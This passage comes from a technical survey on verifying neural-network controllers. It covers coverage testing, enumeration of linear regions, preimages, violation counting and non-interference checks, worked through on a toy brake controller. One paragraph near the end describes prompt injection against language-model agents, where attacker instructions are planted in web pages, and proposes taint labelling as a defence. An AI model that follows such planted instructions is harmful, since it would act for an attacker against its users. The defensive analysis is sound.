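| d = 9, v = 1, t = 45 | h3, h4 | −4 (no braking) | yes |

The fault appears only when the cabin is hot and the car ahead is close, and neither test includes both conditions. Neuron coverage counts each unit separately, so it does not show that the combination is untested.

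Experiments on trained networks support this conclusion. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites earlier work in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100 percent neuron coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared several coverage criteria with measures of robustness. The correlation was limited, and networks even tended weakly to be less robust when the tests had higher neuron coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage directly with the faults that test sets exposed, and concluded that it is not a good indicator of fault detection. According to *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), coverage is also ineffective for choosing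 which tests to run first.

Researchers have responded with more elaborate measures. Neural Coverage (2023) drops the thresholds and measures how widely the units' values vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues object that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set checks everything the smaller one did. The Neural Coverage paper proposes counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop, while neuron coverage has a maximum that is too easy to reach.

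The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) similarly criticises concolic testing for optimising coverage of unit activations, which are a shallow representation of what a network does. Concolic testing can still find real violations, but a high coverage score is poor evidence that none remain.

### When written code calls a network

Ordinary code usually surrounds the network, preparing its inputs, calling it and acting on its output. If a program analyser can't analyse the network itself, it must allow for the call returning any value. Analysing only the network doesn't show which inputs the surrounding code can produce.

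Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, joined the two kinds of tool. Their test case was Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. About 400 lines of C move a vehicle around a map for up to 50 steps, and a network with 14 inputs and 9 outputs chooses the acceleration at each step. The combined analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Crab, an abstract-interpretation tool, works through the C code and computes an over-approximation of the vehicle's possible states just before the call.
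2. It passes this set to a network analyser, either DeepSymbol or Eran, which bounds the network's outputs without listing its paths.
3. The network analyser returns an over-approximation of the accelerations that the network can choose from those states.
4. Crab continues through the code with these accelerations only, and goes round the loop until another pass adds no new states.

The conversion between the tools can make a proof fail. Suppose the network can output only acceleration 1 or acceleration 7. If Crab can store only a single range, it has to record "1 to 7", which adds five accelerations that the network never outputs, and one of these might lead to a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore set Crab to store combinations of ranges.

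The experiments covered 26 variants with different maps, training quality and sources of randomness. In one group, the vehicle could fail to accelerate at any step unless it was within three cells of an obstacle. In another, the network could choose any acceleration whose confidence score might exceed 0.25. The table gives the number of starting cells for which Crab and DeepSymbol proved that a vehicle with a well-trained network always reaches the goal without crashing.

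| Map | Acceleration can fail | Network's choice can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35 cells) | 216 | 170 |
| Large (30 × 33 cells) | 455 | 109 |
| Ring (45 × 50 cells) | 499 | 195 |

With failing acceleration, the proofs covered the vast majority of starting cells. Crab on its own could not prove any cell safe, even at its most precise settings, because a vehicle that may accelerate in any direction can always crash. A cell without a proof may still be safe. Networks with less training yielded fewer proofs.

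The method can also account for safeguards in the written code. In some variants, the program called the network up to three more times to look ahead, and reversed the acceleration if it predicted a crash. The analysers could then prove some additional cells, but the average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes. A few cells that they could prove with one extra call became too complex with three.

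These proofs cover the network and the code together over many steps, which DeepCheck and concolic testing don't do. They are possible partly because the vehicle, unlike a real car, is a short program with whole-number positions and exact rules of motion.

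## Can every behaviour that reaches the actuators be listed?

For a very small network, every behaviour that reaches the actuators can be listed. The faulty brake controller has nine feasible activation patterns, each with its own linear formula, and together they cover everything it can do to the brakes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, a number with 91 digits. Most of those patterns are impossible, so whether a complete list is feasible depends on how many remain.

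### How many patterns can occur

Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. In the brake controller, the boundaries of h1 and h2 are parallel and cut the space into three slices according to v − d. If b is 41, the boundaries of h3 and h4 cut each slice into three according to temperature, which gives nine regions. If b is 40, the boundaries of h3 and h4 coincide, which gives six regions.

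Training rarely produces parallel boundaries. For m boundaries in random positions and n inputs, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m boundaries. Four random boundaries and three inputs give 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 regions. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, which grows far more slowly than 2ᵐ.

In later layers, a boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier one, and a bent boundary can cut the space into many more pieces. The largest possible number of regions therefore grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks stay far below this maximum. For a network with N ReLUs, n inputs and random weights, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

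(T × N)ⁿ / n!

provided that N is at least n. The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the inputs and how widely the biases are spread. Depth does not appear in the formula. To create extra regions, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves, and this takes either very steep slopes or close coordination between weights. Random weights are unlikely to provide either.

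Training could in principle make T large. Hanin and Rolnick have no proof that it doesn't, but they tested this experimentally. In networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, the number of regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space started at about N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It stayed at a similar level when networks had to memorise random labels, a task that would benefit from more regions.

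Nⁿ/n! is about 20 billion for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, if T is left out. Two sets of exact counts suggest this is the right order of magnitude. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) varied only the intruder's position in a trained ACAS Xu network and found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions, where the formula for two inputs gives 45,000. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) trained networks with five inputs and 64 ReLUs and found about 5 million regions on average, where the formula gives 9 million.

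The bound is too large to help with a controller that steers by camera, because n is then the number of pixel values. With 1,000 pixels and 10,000 ReLUs, Nⁿ/n! has more than 1,400 digits. If the inputs outnumber the ReLUs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of possible on/off patterns, so it excludes none of them. The digit classifier that Gopinath and colleagues analysed with DeepCheck has only 40 ReLUs but 784 inputs, so the bound allows about a trillion regions.

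*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that when there are too many regions to list, an analyst could explore outwards from ordinary inputs and list only those that matter in practice, since many regions are extremely rare or lie far outside the system's operating range. Leaving out impossible sensor readings is harmless, but leaving out rare regions is riskier because a dangerous behaviour may occupy only a small part of the operating range.

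### Enumerating the regions exactly

*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) describes region subdivision, an exact method. The method starts with the whole input range as a single region, then takes the units one by one and cuts every region that the unit's boundary crosses. On the faulty brake controller, there are two regions after h1, three after h2, six after h3 and nine after h4.

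The exact star-set method, which Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published in 2019, analyses the network one layer at a time. A star set compactly describes a set of values by a centre, some directions and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. A layer's weighted sums turn one star set into another. Where a ReLU could be either on or off, the method splits the set in two. The final collection of sets contains exactly the outputs the network can produce.

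Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, point out a weakness of layer-by-layer methods. They must keep every piece in memory, and they produce nothing usable if they stop before the last layer. RPM instead finishes one region before moving to the next. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists Gaines and Bi's algorithm as another of this kind. On the faulty brake controller, such a search runs as follows:

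1. It runs the network on any input, say d = 3, v = 8 and t = 20, and records the pattern: h1 and h2 on, h3 and h4 off.
2. It writes down the region's four conditions, v − d > −2, v − d > 2, t ≤ 40 and t ≤ 41.
3. It uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to discard conditions that the others already imply. Only v − d > 2 and t ≤ 40 remain, so the region has two neighbours inside the sensor ranges.
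4. It crosses each remaining boundary by switching the corresponding unit, h2 or h3, and repeats the process from the new regions until it finds no more.

Gaines and Bi proved that, except for rare degenerate choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so its regions average at most ten neighbours. Listing the regions is difficult because there are so many to visit.

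| Network | Inputs varied | Regions | Enumerated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, with headings and speeds fixed | 2 | 30,769 to 38,965 | Sotoudeh and Thakur |
| Model of a taxiing aircraft | 2 | 93,298 | Vincent and Schwager |
| Four layers of 16 ReLUs, trained on synthetic data | 5 | about 5 million | Gaines and Bi |
| Predictor of house prices with 128 ReLUs | 8 | over 8 million, search stopped | Gaines and Bi |

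Sotoudeh and Thakur needed 10 to 13 seconds for each ACAS Xu slice, processing about 3,000 regions a second. If that speed carried over to five inputs, 20 billion regions would take about 77 days, but they developed their method for two-dimensional slices. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours to analyse their taxiing model. At that rate, 20 billion regions would take more than a thousand years on the same computer.

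The taxiing aircraft steers by camera, but its model has only two inputs, the distance from the runway's centreline and the heading error. Vincent and Schwager added a network that generates an approximate camera image from those two numbers, then joined it to the controller and to a learned model of the aircraft's motion. This makes enumeration possible, but the results cover only the images that the added network can generate, whereas a real camera could also capture a shadow or a puddle.

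A region-by-region search can stop as soon as it finds a violation. Vincent and Schwager tested their method, RPM, on four ACAS Xu networks, using the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Two networks violate the rule, and RPM found a violation in each within 0.01 seconds, while the fastest layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. The other two satisfy it, so RPM had to check every region the rule covers. This took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

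Once a list exists, an analyst can reuse it. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite, each with two state variables. They used the regions in the list to calculate every state the system could reach after one step, then two, and so on for up to an hour.

| Controller | Steps checked using the regions | Steps checked with Reluplex |
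|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, with a violation at the last | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, was slower because it cannot carry results over from one step to the next. It never got far enough to find the pendulum's failure.

### Which inputs lead to a given command?

An engineer worried about a particular command can look for the inputs that cause it. The preimage of a set of commands Y is the set of all inputs x for which π(x) lies in Y. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this set the *weakest precondition*.

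Take the command "no braking", meaning u ≤ 0, in the faulty brake controller. Going through its nine regions and combining the results gives three cases:

- v − d ≤ −2, so the gap is comfortably larger than the closing speed;
- t ≥ 41, whatever the gap and closing speed;
- 40 < t < 41 and v − d + 2 ≤ 4(t − 40), a wedge between the other two.

An engineer would want the first case and would see the fault in the second at once. The nine separate formulas contain the same information but are much harder to read.

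Within a single region the network is linear, so the preimage there is defined by the region's own conditions plus one linear condition for each limit on the command. Computing an exact preimage can therefore require the full list of regions. Vincent and Schwager found an exception for networks that are continuous and invertible, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input. For these networks, the preimage of a connected set is also connected, so the search can start inside the preimage and stop at its edge. For ten steps of a learned model of an oscillator, their search visited 2,735 regions instead of 33,946 and took 1 minute instead of 16. A model that maps one state to the next can be invertible, but a controller that maps five sensor readings to one command cannot, because many different readings must lead to the same command.

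Other tools approximate the preimage. INVPROP computes an outer approximation, a set that contains the whole preimage, and PREMAP can also compute an inner approximation, a set that lies entirely within the preimage. Suppose the gap is 3 and the closing speed 8, so that the faulty controller releases the brakes at 41 degrees and above. The outer approximation t ≥ 39 would prove that the brakes always work below 39 degrees, and the inner approximation t ≥ 43 would prove that they always fail at 43 degrees and above. Between 39 and 43 degrees, the two approximations would not show whether the brakes work. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) takes a probabilistic approach to such bounds.

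Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact preimages to map what an ACAS Xu network advises for each position of the intruder. The maps showed a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. An approximate method took 128 to 153 seconds at its finest setting, and its maps were still less accurate than the exact ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur then repaired several such faults, most of them almost completely, by changing only five weights. One repair introduced a small area of strong right turns on a map that they had not targeted.

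### How much of the input space is unsafe?

A counterexample proves that a network is unsafe but doesn't measure how unsafe it is. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 34 violate a property about a distant and much slower intruder, and a yes-or-no verifier gives all 34 the same verdict. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring the violation rate, which is the share of the inputs under consideration that violate the property.

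Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a range of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the method cuts the range in half and checks each half the same way. For the faulty brake controller with a gap of 3, a closing speed of 8 and temperatures from 0 to 50 degrees, the command is below the required 3 whenever the temperature exceeds 40.25, so the true violation rate is 19.5 percent. After four cuts, the method has shown that all temperatures up to 37.5 degrees are safe and all those from 40.625 upwards are unsafe. The rate must therefore be between 18.75 and 25 percent, and further cuts narrow these bounds.

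With one input, only the piece containing the switch between safe and unsafe needs further cuts. With more inputs, the border between safe and unsafe is a surface, and the number of pieces along it grows quickly. The exact count took 3 to 4 hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. It had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs, or for any of the ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues report.

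A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks to show that finding one violation is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues later showed that each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting violations also counts the formula's solutions. Counting violations is therefore *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P"), and a fast way to do it would also solve a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Listing all the safe or unsafe inputs is at least as hard, since adding up the sizes of the list's entries would give the count.

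Marzari and colleagues therefore turned to random sampling. Their tool CountingProVe estimates the violation rate like this:

1. It samples inputs that violate the property and cuts the input range at their median, so that roughly half the violations lie on each side.
2. It picks one side at random and discards the other.
3. It repeats these steps until the remaining piece is small enough for a quick exact count.
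4. It doubles the count once for every cut and reduces the result slightly as a safety margin.

One such estimate can be badly wrong, so the tool makes 350 and keeps the lowest, which has less than a 1 percent chance of being too high. Doing the same for safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate. For one ACAS Xu network, the rate was between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. This is a share of the input space, so it equals the chance of a violation in flight only if every situation is equally likely.

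*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists the safe areas themselves. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a box (a range for each input). If all of them satisfy the property, the tool lists the box as safe. If all of them violate it, the box counts as unsafe, and if the results are mixed, the tool cuts the box in two. The guarantee comes from Samuel Wilks's 1942 result that, with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of all further samples will be no lower than the lowest of the first n. With R = 99.5 percent and n = 3,500, this probability is so close to 1 that the tool can examine thousands of boxes and the confidence in all the results together is still 99.9 percent.

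For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes. It found 78.5 percent of the input space to be safe, close to the true figure of 79.1 percent. For one ACAS Xu network, it listed 2,462 safe boxes in 26.9 seconds. They covered 97.47 percent of the inputs, compared with a safe share of 99.25 percent estimated from a million random samples.

In exchange, up to 0.5 percent of each box listed as "safe" may be unsafe, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that some box exceeds that limit. This may be tolerable for scattered errors, but not for a trigger, an input condition that switches the network into behaviour its users do not expect. If a trigger fills a millionth of a box, there is a more than 99 percent chance that all 3,500 samples will miss it. With five inputs, such a trigger could still span 6 percent of the box's width along each input.

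Counting can be made more trustworthy for *binarized* networks, in which each weight and unit has only two possible values. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that lets the user set the tolerance and confidence level, and produces a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate guards against bugs in the counter, but the count is still approximate. The method also doesn't carry over to ordinary controllers because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, converting a network to binarized form generally changes which inputs violate a property.

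### Why a complete list is not an inventory

A full list of the roughly 20 billion regions of an ACAS Xu network would contain about 1.8 trillion numbers, while the network itself has about 13,000 parameters. Each region's entry would have about ten boundary conditions and five score formulas, with six numbers in each, or roughly 90 numbers in all. A reviewer who spent one second on each entry would need more than 600 years to get through the list.

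Reading the list faster would not help much, because each region marks off a piece of the network's arithmetic rather than a distinct behaviour. A single behaviour, such as turning left when an intruder approaches from the right, may be spread over millions of regions. One region can also contain two different advisories, if the advisory with the lowest score changes partway across it. In the taxiing model, the most interesting property is that the aircraft can settle into either of two steady states, depending on where it starts. This cannot be seen in any single entry of the model's list, even though the list has only 93,298 entries. Vincent and Schwager discovered it by solving for the states in which the model stays put and then working backwards to the starting points that lead to each one.

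Sotoudeh and Thakur's maps come closer to a full list, since each one condenses more than 30,000 regions into a few coloured areas that an engineer can judge by eye. But each map covers only one heading for the intruder and one speed for each aircraft. With 20 values for each of those three inputs, one network would need 8,000 maps and all 45 networks would need 360,000. A fault that occurs only between the chosen values would not appear on any of them.

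## Can information-flow tracking show which inputs move the actuators?

A complete list of a network's behaviours is usually too long to use, but engineers often have a narrower question, such as whether the cabin temperature can affect the brakes. Ordinary taint tracking can't answer this for a typical neural network, because it marks every input as affecting every output. An exact test compares two copies of the network, but trained networks usually fail it because of differences too small to matter. It is more useful to measure how much an input can change the command.

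### Why taint tracking marks everything

In a fully connected network, each unit's weighted sum includes every value from the layer before. Urban's *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* gives a small example program with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and two outputs. The first calculation is −0.31 times one input plus 0.99 times the other, minus 0.63, so the result carries the labels of both inputs. The second calculation also uses both inputs, so its result and every later value carry both labels, whatever the weights are.

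The same happens in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. All five inputs reach all 50 units, so each of the five advisory scores gets all five labels. A tracker would give this result for a well-trained network, a badly trained one or one with random weights.

The brake controller has fewer connections, because its hand-picked weights include zeros, but taint tracking still can't distinguish its two versions. Whether b is 40 or 41, the labels for gap and closing speed reach h1 and h2, the label for temperature reaches h3 and h4, and all three labels reach u. When b is 40, h3 and h4 always cancel, but a tracker combines labels one operation at a time, so it misses the cancellation. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a two-line program that adds y to x and then subtracts y. The result is always x, but it still carries the label of y.

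A tracker that observes single runs and follows only explicit flows also cannot distinguish the two versions. If the program has an if-statement for each ReLU, a unit that is off receives the constant 0, which has no label. In both versions, the command then carries the temperature label exactly when t is above 40, so the tracker's results are identical for every input.

### Comparing two copies of the network

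The engineer wants to establish non-interference, which here means that changing the temperature alone never changes the command. Most verifiers reason about one run at a time, but non-interference is a property of pairs of runs. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) describes a solution for programs called *self-composition*. The analyst joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, gives both copies the same public inputs, and uses an ordinary verifier to check that their outputs always match.

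For the brake controller, the check works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the network with the same weights.
2. Give both copies the same gap d and closing speed v, but give one the temperature t and the other an independent temperature t′.
3. Subtract the second command, u′, from the first, u.
4. Ask a verifier whether the result can ever differ from zero.

The units h1 and h2 have the same values in both copies, so they drop out of the subtraction:

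u − u′ = 4(h4 − h3) − 4(h4′ − h3′).

If b is 40, then h3 and h4 are equal at every temperature, so the difference is always 0. If b is 41, the verifier can prove that temperature can affect the brakes by returning one pair of inputs, with a gap of 2, a closing speed of 8, and temperatures of 20 and 41 degrees. Both copies have h1 = 8 and h2 = 4. In the first, h3 and h4 are both 0 and the command is 4. In the second, h3 is 1 and h4 is 0, so the command is 0.

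The second copy makes the analysis take more computation. The faulty controller has nine regions on its own, but the joined version has 27 combinations, because within each of the three slices of v − d, each copy can be in any of three temperature ranges. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs in total.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues built such double networks and checked them with Marabou, a later verifier from Katz and others. Their networks had up to 50 units and classified people rather than controlling machines. One test was whether two people who differed in gender, age or ethnicity could get different decisions. Their other inputs could also differ slightly, so some pairs were bound to fall on opposite sides of the border between two decisions. Athavale and colleagues therefore counted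 a pair only if the network was confident about at least one of the two decisions.

For a network that assesses credit risk, Marabou proved in 10 to 11 seconds that neither gender nor age could change a decision made with more than 50 percent confidence. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, it found that ethnicity could change decisions made with more than 99 percent confidence. It also proved that ethnicity could not change decisions made with more than 99.9 percent confidence, but that proof took 171 minutes. An ACAS Xu network has six times as many units as the larger of these two networks.

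### Exact non-interference is a strict test

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that any tool that can check whether two networks are equivalent can also decide non-interference. In the brake example, both networks would receive d, v, t and t′, but the first would ignore t′ and the second would ignore t. The two networks are equivalent exactly when temperature has no effect. An engineer would have to write a program to duplicate the network and connect the inputs, but would not need a new solver.

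Wurm also proves that the problem is *co-NP-complete* for ReLU networks. This means that a "no" answer always has a short proof, a pair of inputs that produce different commands, but no known method can always confirm a "yes" quickly. Wurm proves this by converting a logical formula into a network whose output is constant exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. Checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits is also co-NP-complete, so in this sense non-interference is no harder than ordinary verification.

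The paper is a single-author preprint. Wurm says that he used a language model to propose definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof himself. The non-interference proof is only a few lines long once the network for the formula has been built, so other researchers can check it easily.

His definition covers all real numbers and doesn't restrict inputs to an operating range. Suppose a cooling system always keeps the cabin at or below 40 degrees. The version with b = 41 would then brake correctly for every reading it could receive but still violate the definition. Adding the sensor ranges as linear conditions solves this, and Wurm's general argument that such problems lie in co-NP still applies.

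A more serious drawback is that a controller fails non-interference if a supposedly irrelevant input has any effect on its output, however small. Wurm argues that if such an input correlates with anything in the training data, the network will depend on it, though usually far too little to matter. He reports no experiment, but the brake controller illustrates the problem. If b is 40.001, temperature can change the command by at most 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 4, yet the controller fails the test just as it does when b is 41.

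Wurm proposes an alternative from privacy research. It compares the set of outputs from one group of inputs with the set from another, and requires every output in each set to be close to some output in the other. He places this problem in a higher complexity class than non-interference. It would also be a poor test for a controller. A controller that braked fully for a distant car and not at all for a near one, but only in a hot cabin, would pass. Its possible commands would still run from 0 to 4, so the hot and cold sets would be identical.

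A simpler condition suits controllers better. It says that changing the temperature alone may change the command by at most a tolerance δ:

|π(d, v, t) − π(d, v, t′)| ≤ δ.

The two-copy check still works, but the verifier now tests whether u and u′ can differ by more than δ. The condition still concerns pairs of runs, so it remains in co-NP by Wurm's general argument.

### How much does an input matter?

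The smallest tolerance that holds is the largest change that the input can cause on its own. Two other measures are common. A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much the output can change per unit of input, so it bounds the steepest slope. *Quantitative information flow* counts the different outputs that the input can produce and expresses the count in bits. The measures can disagree, as three versions of the brake controller show:

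| Influence of temperature | b = 40 | b = 40.001 | b = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint label on the command | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-interference | holds | fails | fails |
| Largest change in the command | 0 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Steepest slope, per degree | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bits, for d = 3 and v = 8, with whole-number commands | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

**Sensitivity bounds.** A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs. An analyst can calculate a valid K from the weights alone. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so one extra degree changes h3 and h4 by at most 1 each. Each has a weight of size 4 in the command, so the command changes by at most 8 per degree. This bound holds for every input, but it doesn't depend on the biases, so it is 8 for every b. The smallest valid constants are 0 for b = 40 and 4 for the other two versions.

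Even the true slope can be a poor guide to how much braking force the controller loses. The versions with b = 40.001 and b = 41 have the same steepest slope, although the first loses braking force over only a thousandth of a degree. A controller whose command fell steadily by 0.08 per degree would have a gentle slope but lose all four units of braking between 0 and 50 degrees.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks *global robustness*, the property that whenever two inputs differ by at most ε in every reading, the outputs differ by at most δ. The paper gives adaptive cruise control as an example of where this is needed, since similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different commands.

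Their tool, SABRE, bounds the difference between the two copies at every unit. If the final bound is too loose, it picks a unit and analyses positive and negative differences at that unit as separate cases. Across 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu, SABRE solved more problems and took less time than methods that split on whether individual ReLUs are on or off. SABRE is sound but incomplete. To isolate a single input, an analyst can set the allowed difference for the others to zero. The definition that Athavale and colleagues use has a separate tolerance for each input.

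*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) connects sensitivity bounds to non-interference by measuring the distance between chosen properties of the inputs instead of the raw values. If the properties are the gap and closing speed, two readings that differ only in temperature are at distance 0. The commands may differ by at most K times that distance, so they must be equal. The version with b = 41 fails this condition for every K. The paper provides a proof system for programs but no tool for networks.

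Campion and colleagues also mention *software doping*, a term for programs that intentionally deviate from their expected behaviour. Other researchers defined it in 2017 with a similar condition. Such a condition could exclude programs like Volkswagen's firmware, which reduced the AdBlue dose as soon as the car left the test cycle.

Quantitative information flow measures, in bits, how much information a program leaks. It comes from computer security, where some leakage is unavoidable. For example, a password checker reveals a little about the password each time it rejects a guess (Phan, 2015, *Model Counting Modulo Theories*). A program without randomness can leak at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Phan calculates this limit by *model counting*, which means counting the solutions of a logical formula, and reports cutting the analysis of some Linux kernel programs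 from hours to seconds.

In the version with b = 41, with a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8, varying the temperature can produce five whole-number commands from 0 to 4, or about 2.3 bits. But the number of bits is a poor measure of danger. An input that switches the brakes between full force and none conveys one bit, while an input that moves the command harmlessly between 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0 conveys 1.6.

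The two-copy method doesn't extend to this measure either. Phan cites a proof that no fixed number of copies is enough, in general, to decide whether a program leaks less than a given amount. Some counting methods do work on networks. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count how many inputs in a neighbourhood are affected by small changes. Their networks are quantised, meaning the numbers inside can take only a limited set of values.

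Abstract interpretation can also bound an input's influence. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller) presents a way to analyze whether a program uses an input at all. *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) defines two measures of how much an input affects the output. Range is the largest change in the output that changing that input alone can cause, and Outcomes is the largest number of different outputs that changing it alone can produce.

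In one example, a landing alarm calculates a risk from 0 to 3 using one of two approach angles and one of three speeds. The angle matters more by Range, because it can change the risk by 3 while the speed can change it by at most 2. But for any given speed, the angle produces only two different values, and the speed can produce three, so it matters more by Outcomes.

Their analysis works backwards from the outputs. On the brake controller, it would go like this:

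1. Divide the commands into groups, or buckets: no braking (u ≤ 0), partial braking (between 0 and 3) and strong braking (3 or more).
2. For each bucket, compute an over-approximation of the inputs that lead to it.
3. Drop the temperature from these input sets, leaving only gaps and closing speeds.
4. Look for overlaps. If two buckets share a gap and closing speed, temperature may be able to switch the command between them.

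With b = 41, a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8 belong to all three buckets. With b = 40, strong braking requires v − d to be at least 1 and no braking requires it to be at most −2, so those two sets don't overlap. An over-approximation can add false overlaps but can't remove real ones, so the result is a sound upper limit on the influence.

False overlaps can make the limit useless. When Mazzucato and colleagues let the landing angle take any value from −4 to 4, the analysis gave both inputs a score of 3 on both measures. The scores differed only after they split the range at zero. They tested the method on short programs, including a reconstruction of part of the calculation behind Reinhart and Rogoff's economics article "Growth in a Time of Debt". The analysis of that program showed that one figure for Norway had at least twice the influence of any other. They leave neural networks to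 future work. Applying the second step to a network would require an approximate preimage of every bucket.

### Why sampled gradients prove nothing about the rest

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input at one point, and finding it takes little computation. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz present software that uses such slopes to measure the importance of a network's inputs.

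Neutaint (She et al.) uses a neural network to track information flow in an ordinary program. It runs the program on many inputs, trains a network to predict the program's internal values from those inputs, and treats the network's gradients as a measure of influence. On six real programs, it identified the influential input bytes with an average accuracy of 68 percent, a 10 percent improvement on the next-best taint tracker, with about one-fortieth of the overhead. That accuracy is good enough for choosing which bytes to vary in a software test, where a mistake only wastes some effort, but it would not be enough to support a claim that temperature can't affect the brakes.

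In a learned controller, the network is the program itself rather than an approximation of it, so its gradient is exact, but it applies only within the linear region that contains the sampled point. With b = 41, the slope with respect to temperature is 0 below 40 degrees, −4 between 40 and 41, and 0 above 41. For a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8, the slope is zero at both 20 and 45 degrees, although the command is 4 at 20 degrees and 0 at 45.

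If an analyst samples temperatures at random between 0 and 50 degrees, only 2 percent fall on the slope, and 100 samples have a 13 percent chance of missing it. A steeper slope is even easier to miss. Suppose b is 40.001 and the two weights of size 4 grow to size 4,000. The brakes then release within a thousandth of a degree and stay off at all higher temperatures, but 10,000 sampled gradients have an 82 percent chance of all being zero.

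A non-zero slope in a single region proves that the input affects the output. Proving that it has no effect requires a zero slope in every region, which is sufficient because a ReLU network's output never jumps. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 20 billion regions, so a million samples would reach at most one in 20,000.

### Tracking at the boundary

Taint tracking becomes useful again if the tracker treats the whole network as one step that mixes all its inputs. The command then carries the labels of all those inputs, and the analyst concentrates on the written code that determines them. If the designer disconnects the temperature sensor from the brake network, temperature can't affect the command through the network. This guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

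The brakes may need a small correction for temperature. The designer could then use two networks, one that receives only the gap and closing speed and another that also receives the temperature. Hand-written code would limit the second network's output to between −0.2 and 0.2 and add it to the first network's command. Temperature could then change the command by at most 0.4, and an analyst could prove this without examining either network.

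The same approach suits language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads text and chooses which software tools to call. A web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and an analyst can't tell from the weights whether the model will follow them. The surrounding code can label everything the model produces after reading the page as untrusted, and block that output from triggering sensitive actions such as payments. The tracking is as coarse as it is for controllers, because one untrusted page taints all later output, including the harmless parts. Designers can limit this tainting by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

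Boundary tracking covers only routes through the software. If heat distorts the gap sensor's readings, temperature still affects the brakes through d, and no label records it. Information withheld from the network can also reach it through another input. Withholding the steering-wheel angle from a learned engine controller would remove one of the signals that Volkswagen's firmware used to recognise an emissions test, but the controller could still recognise the test cycle if it received the car's speed over time.

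## How is a property proved without listing the paths?

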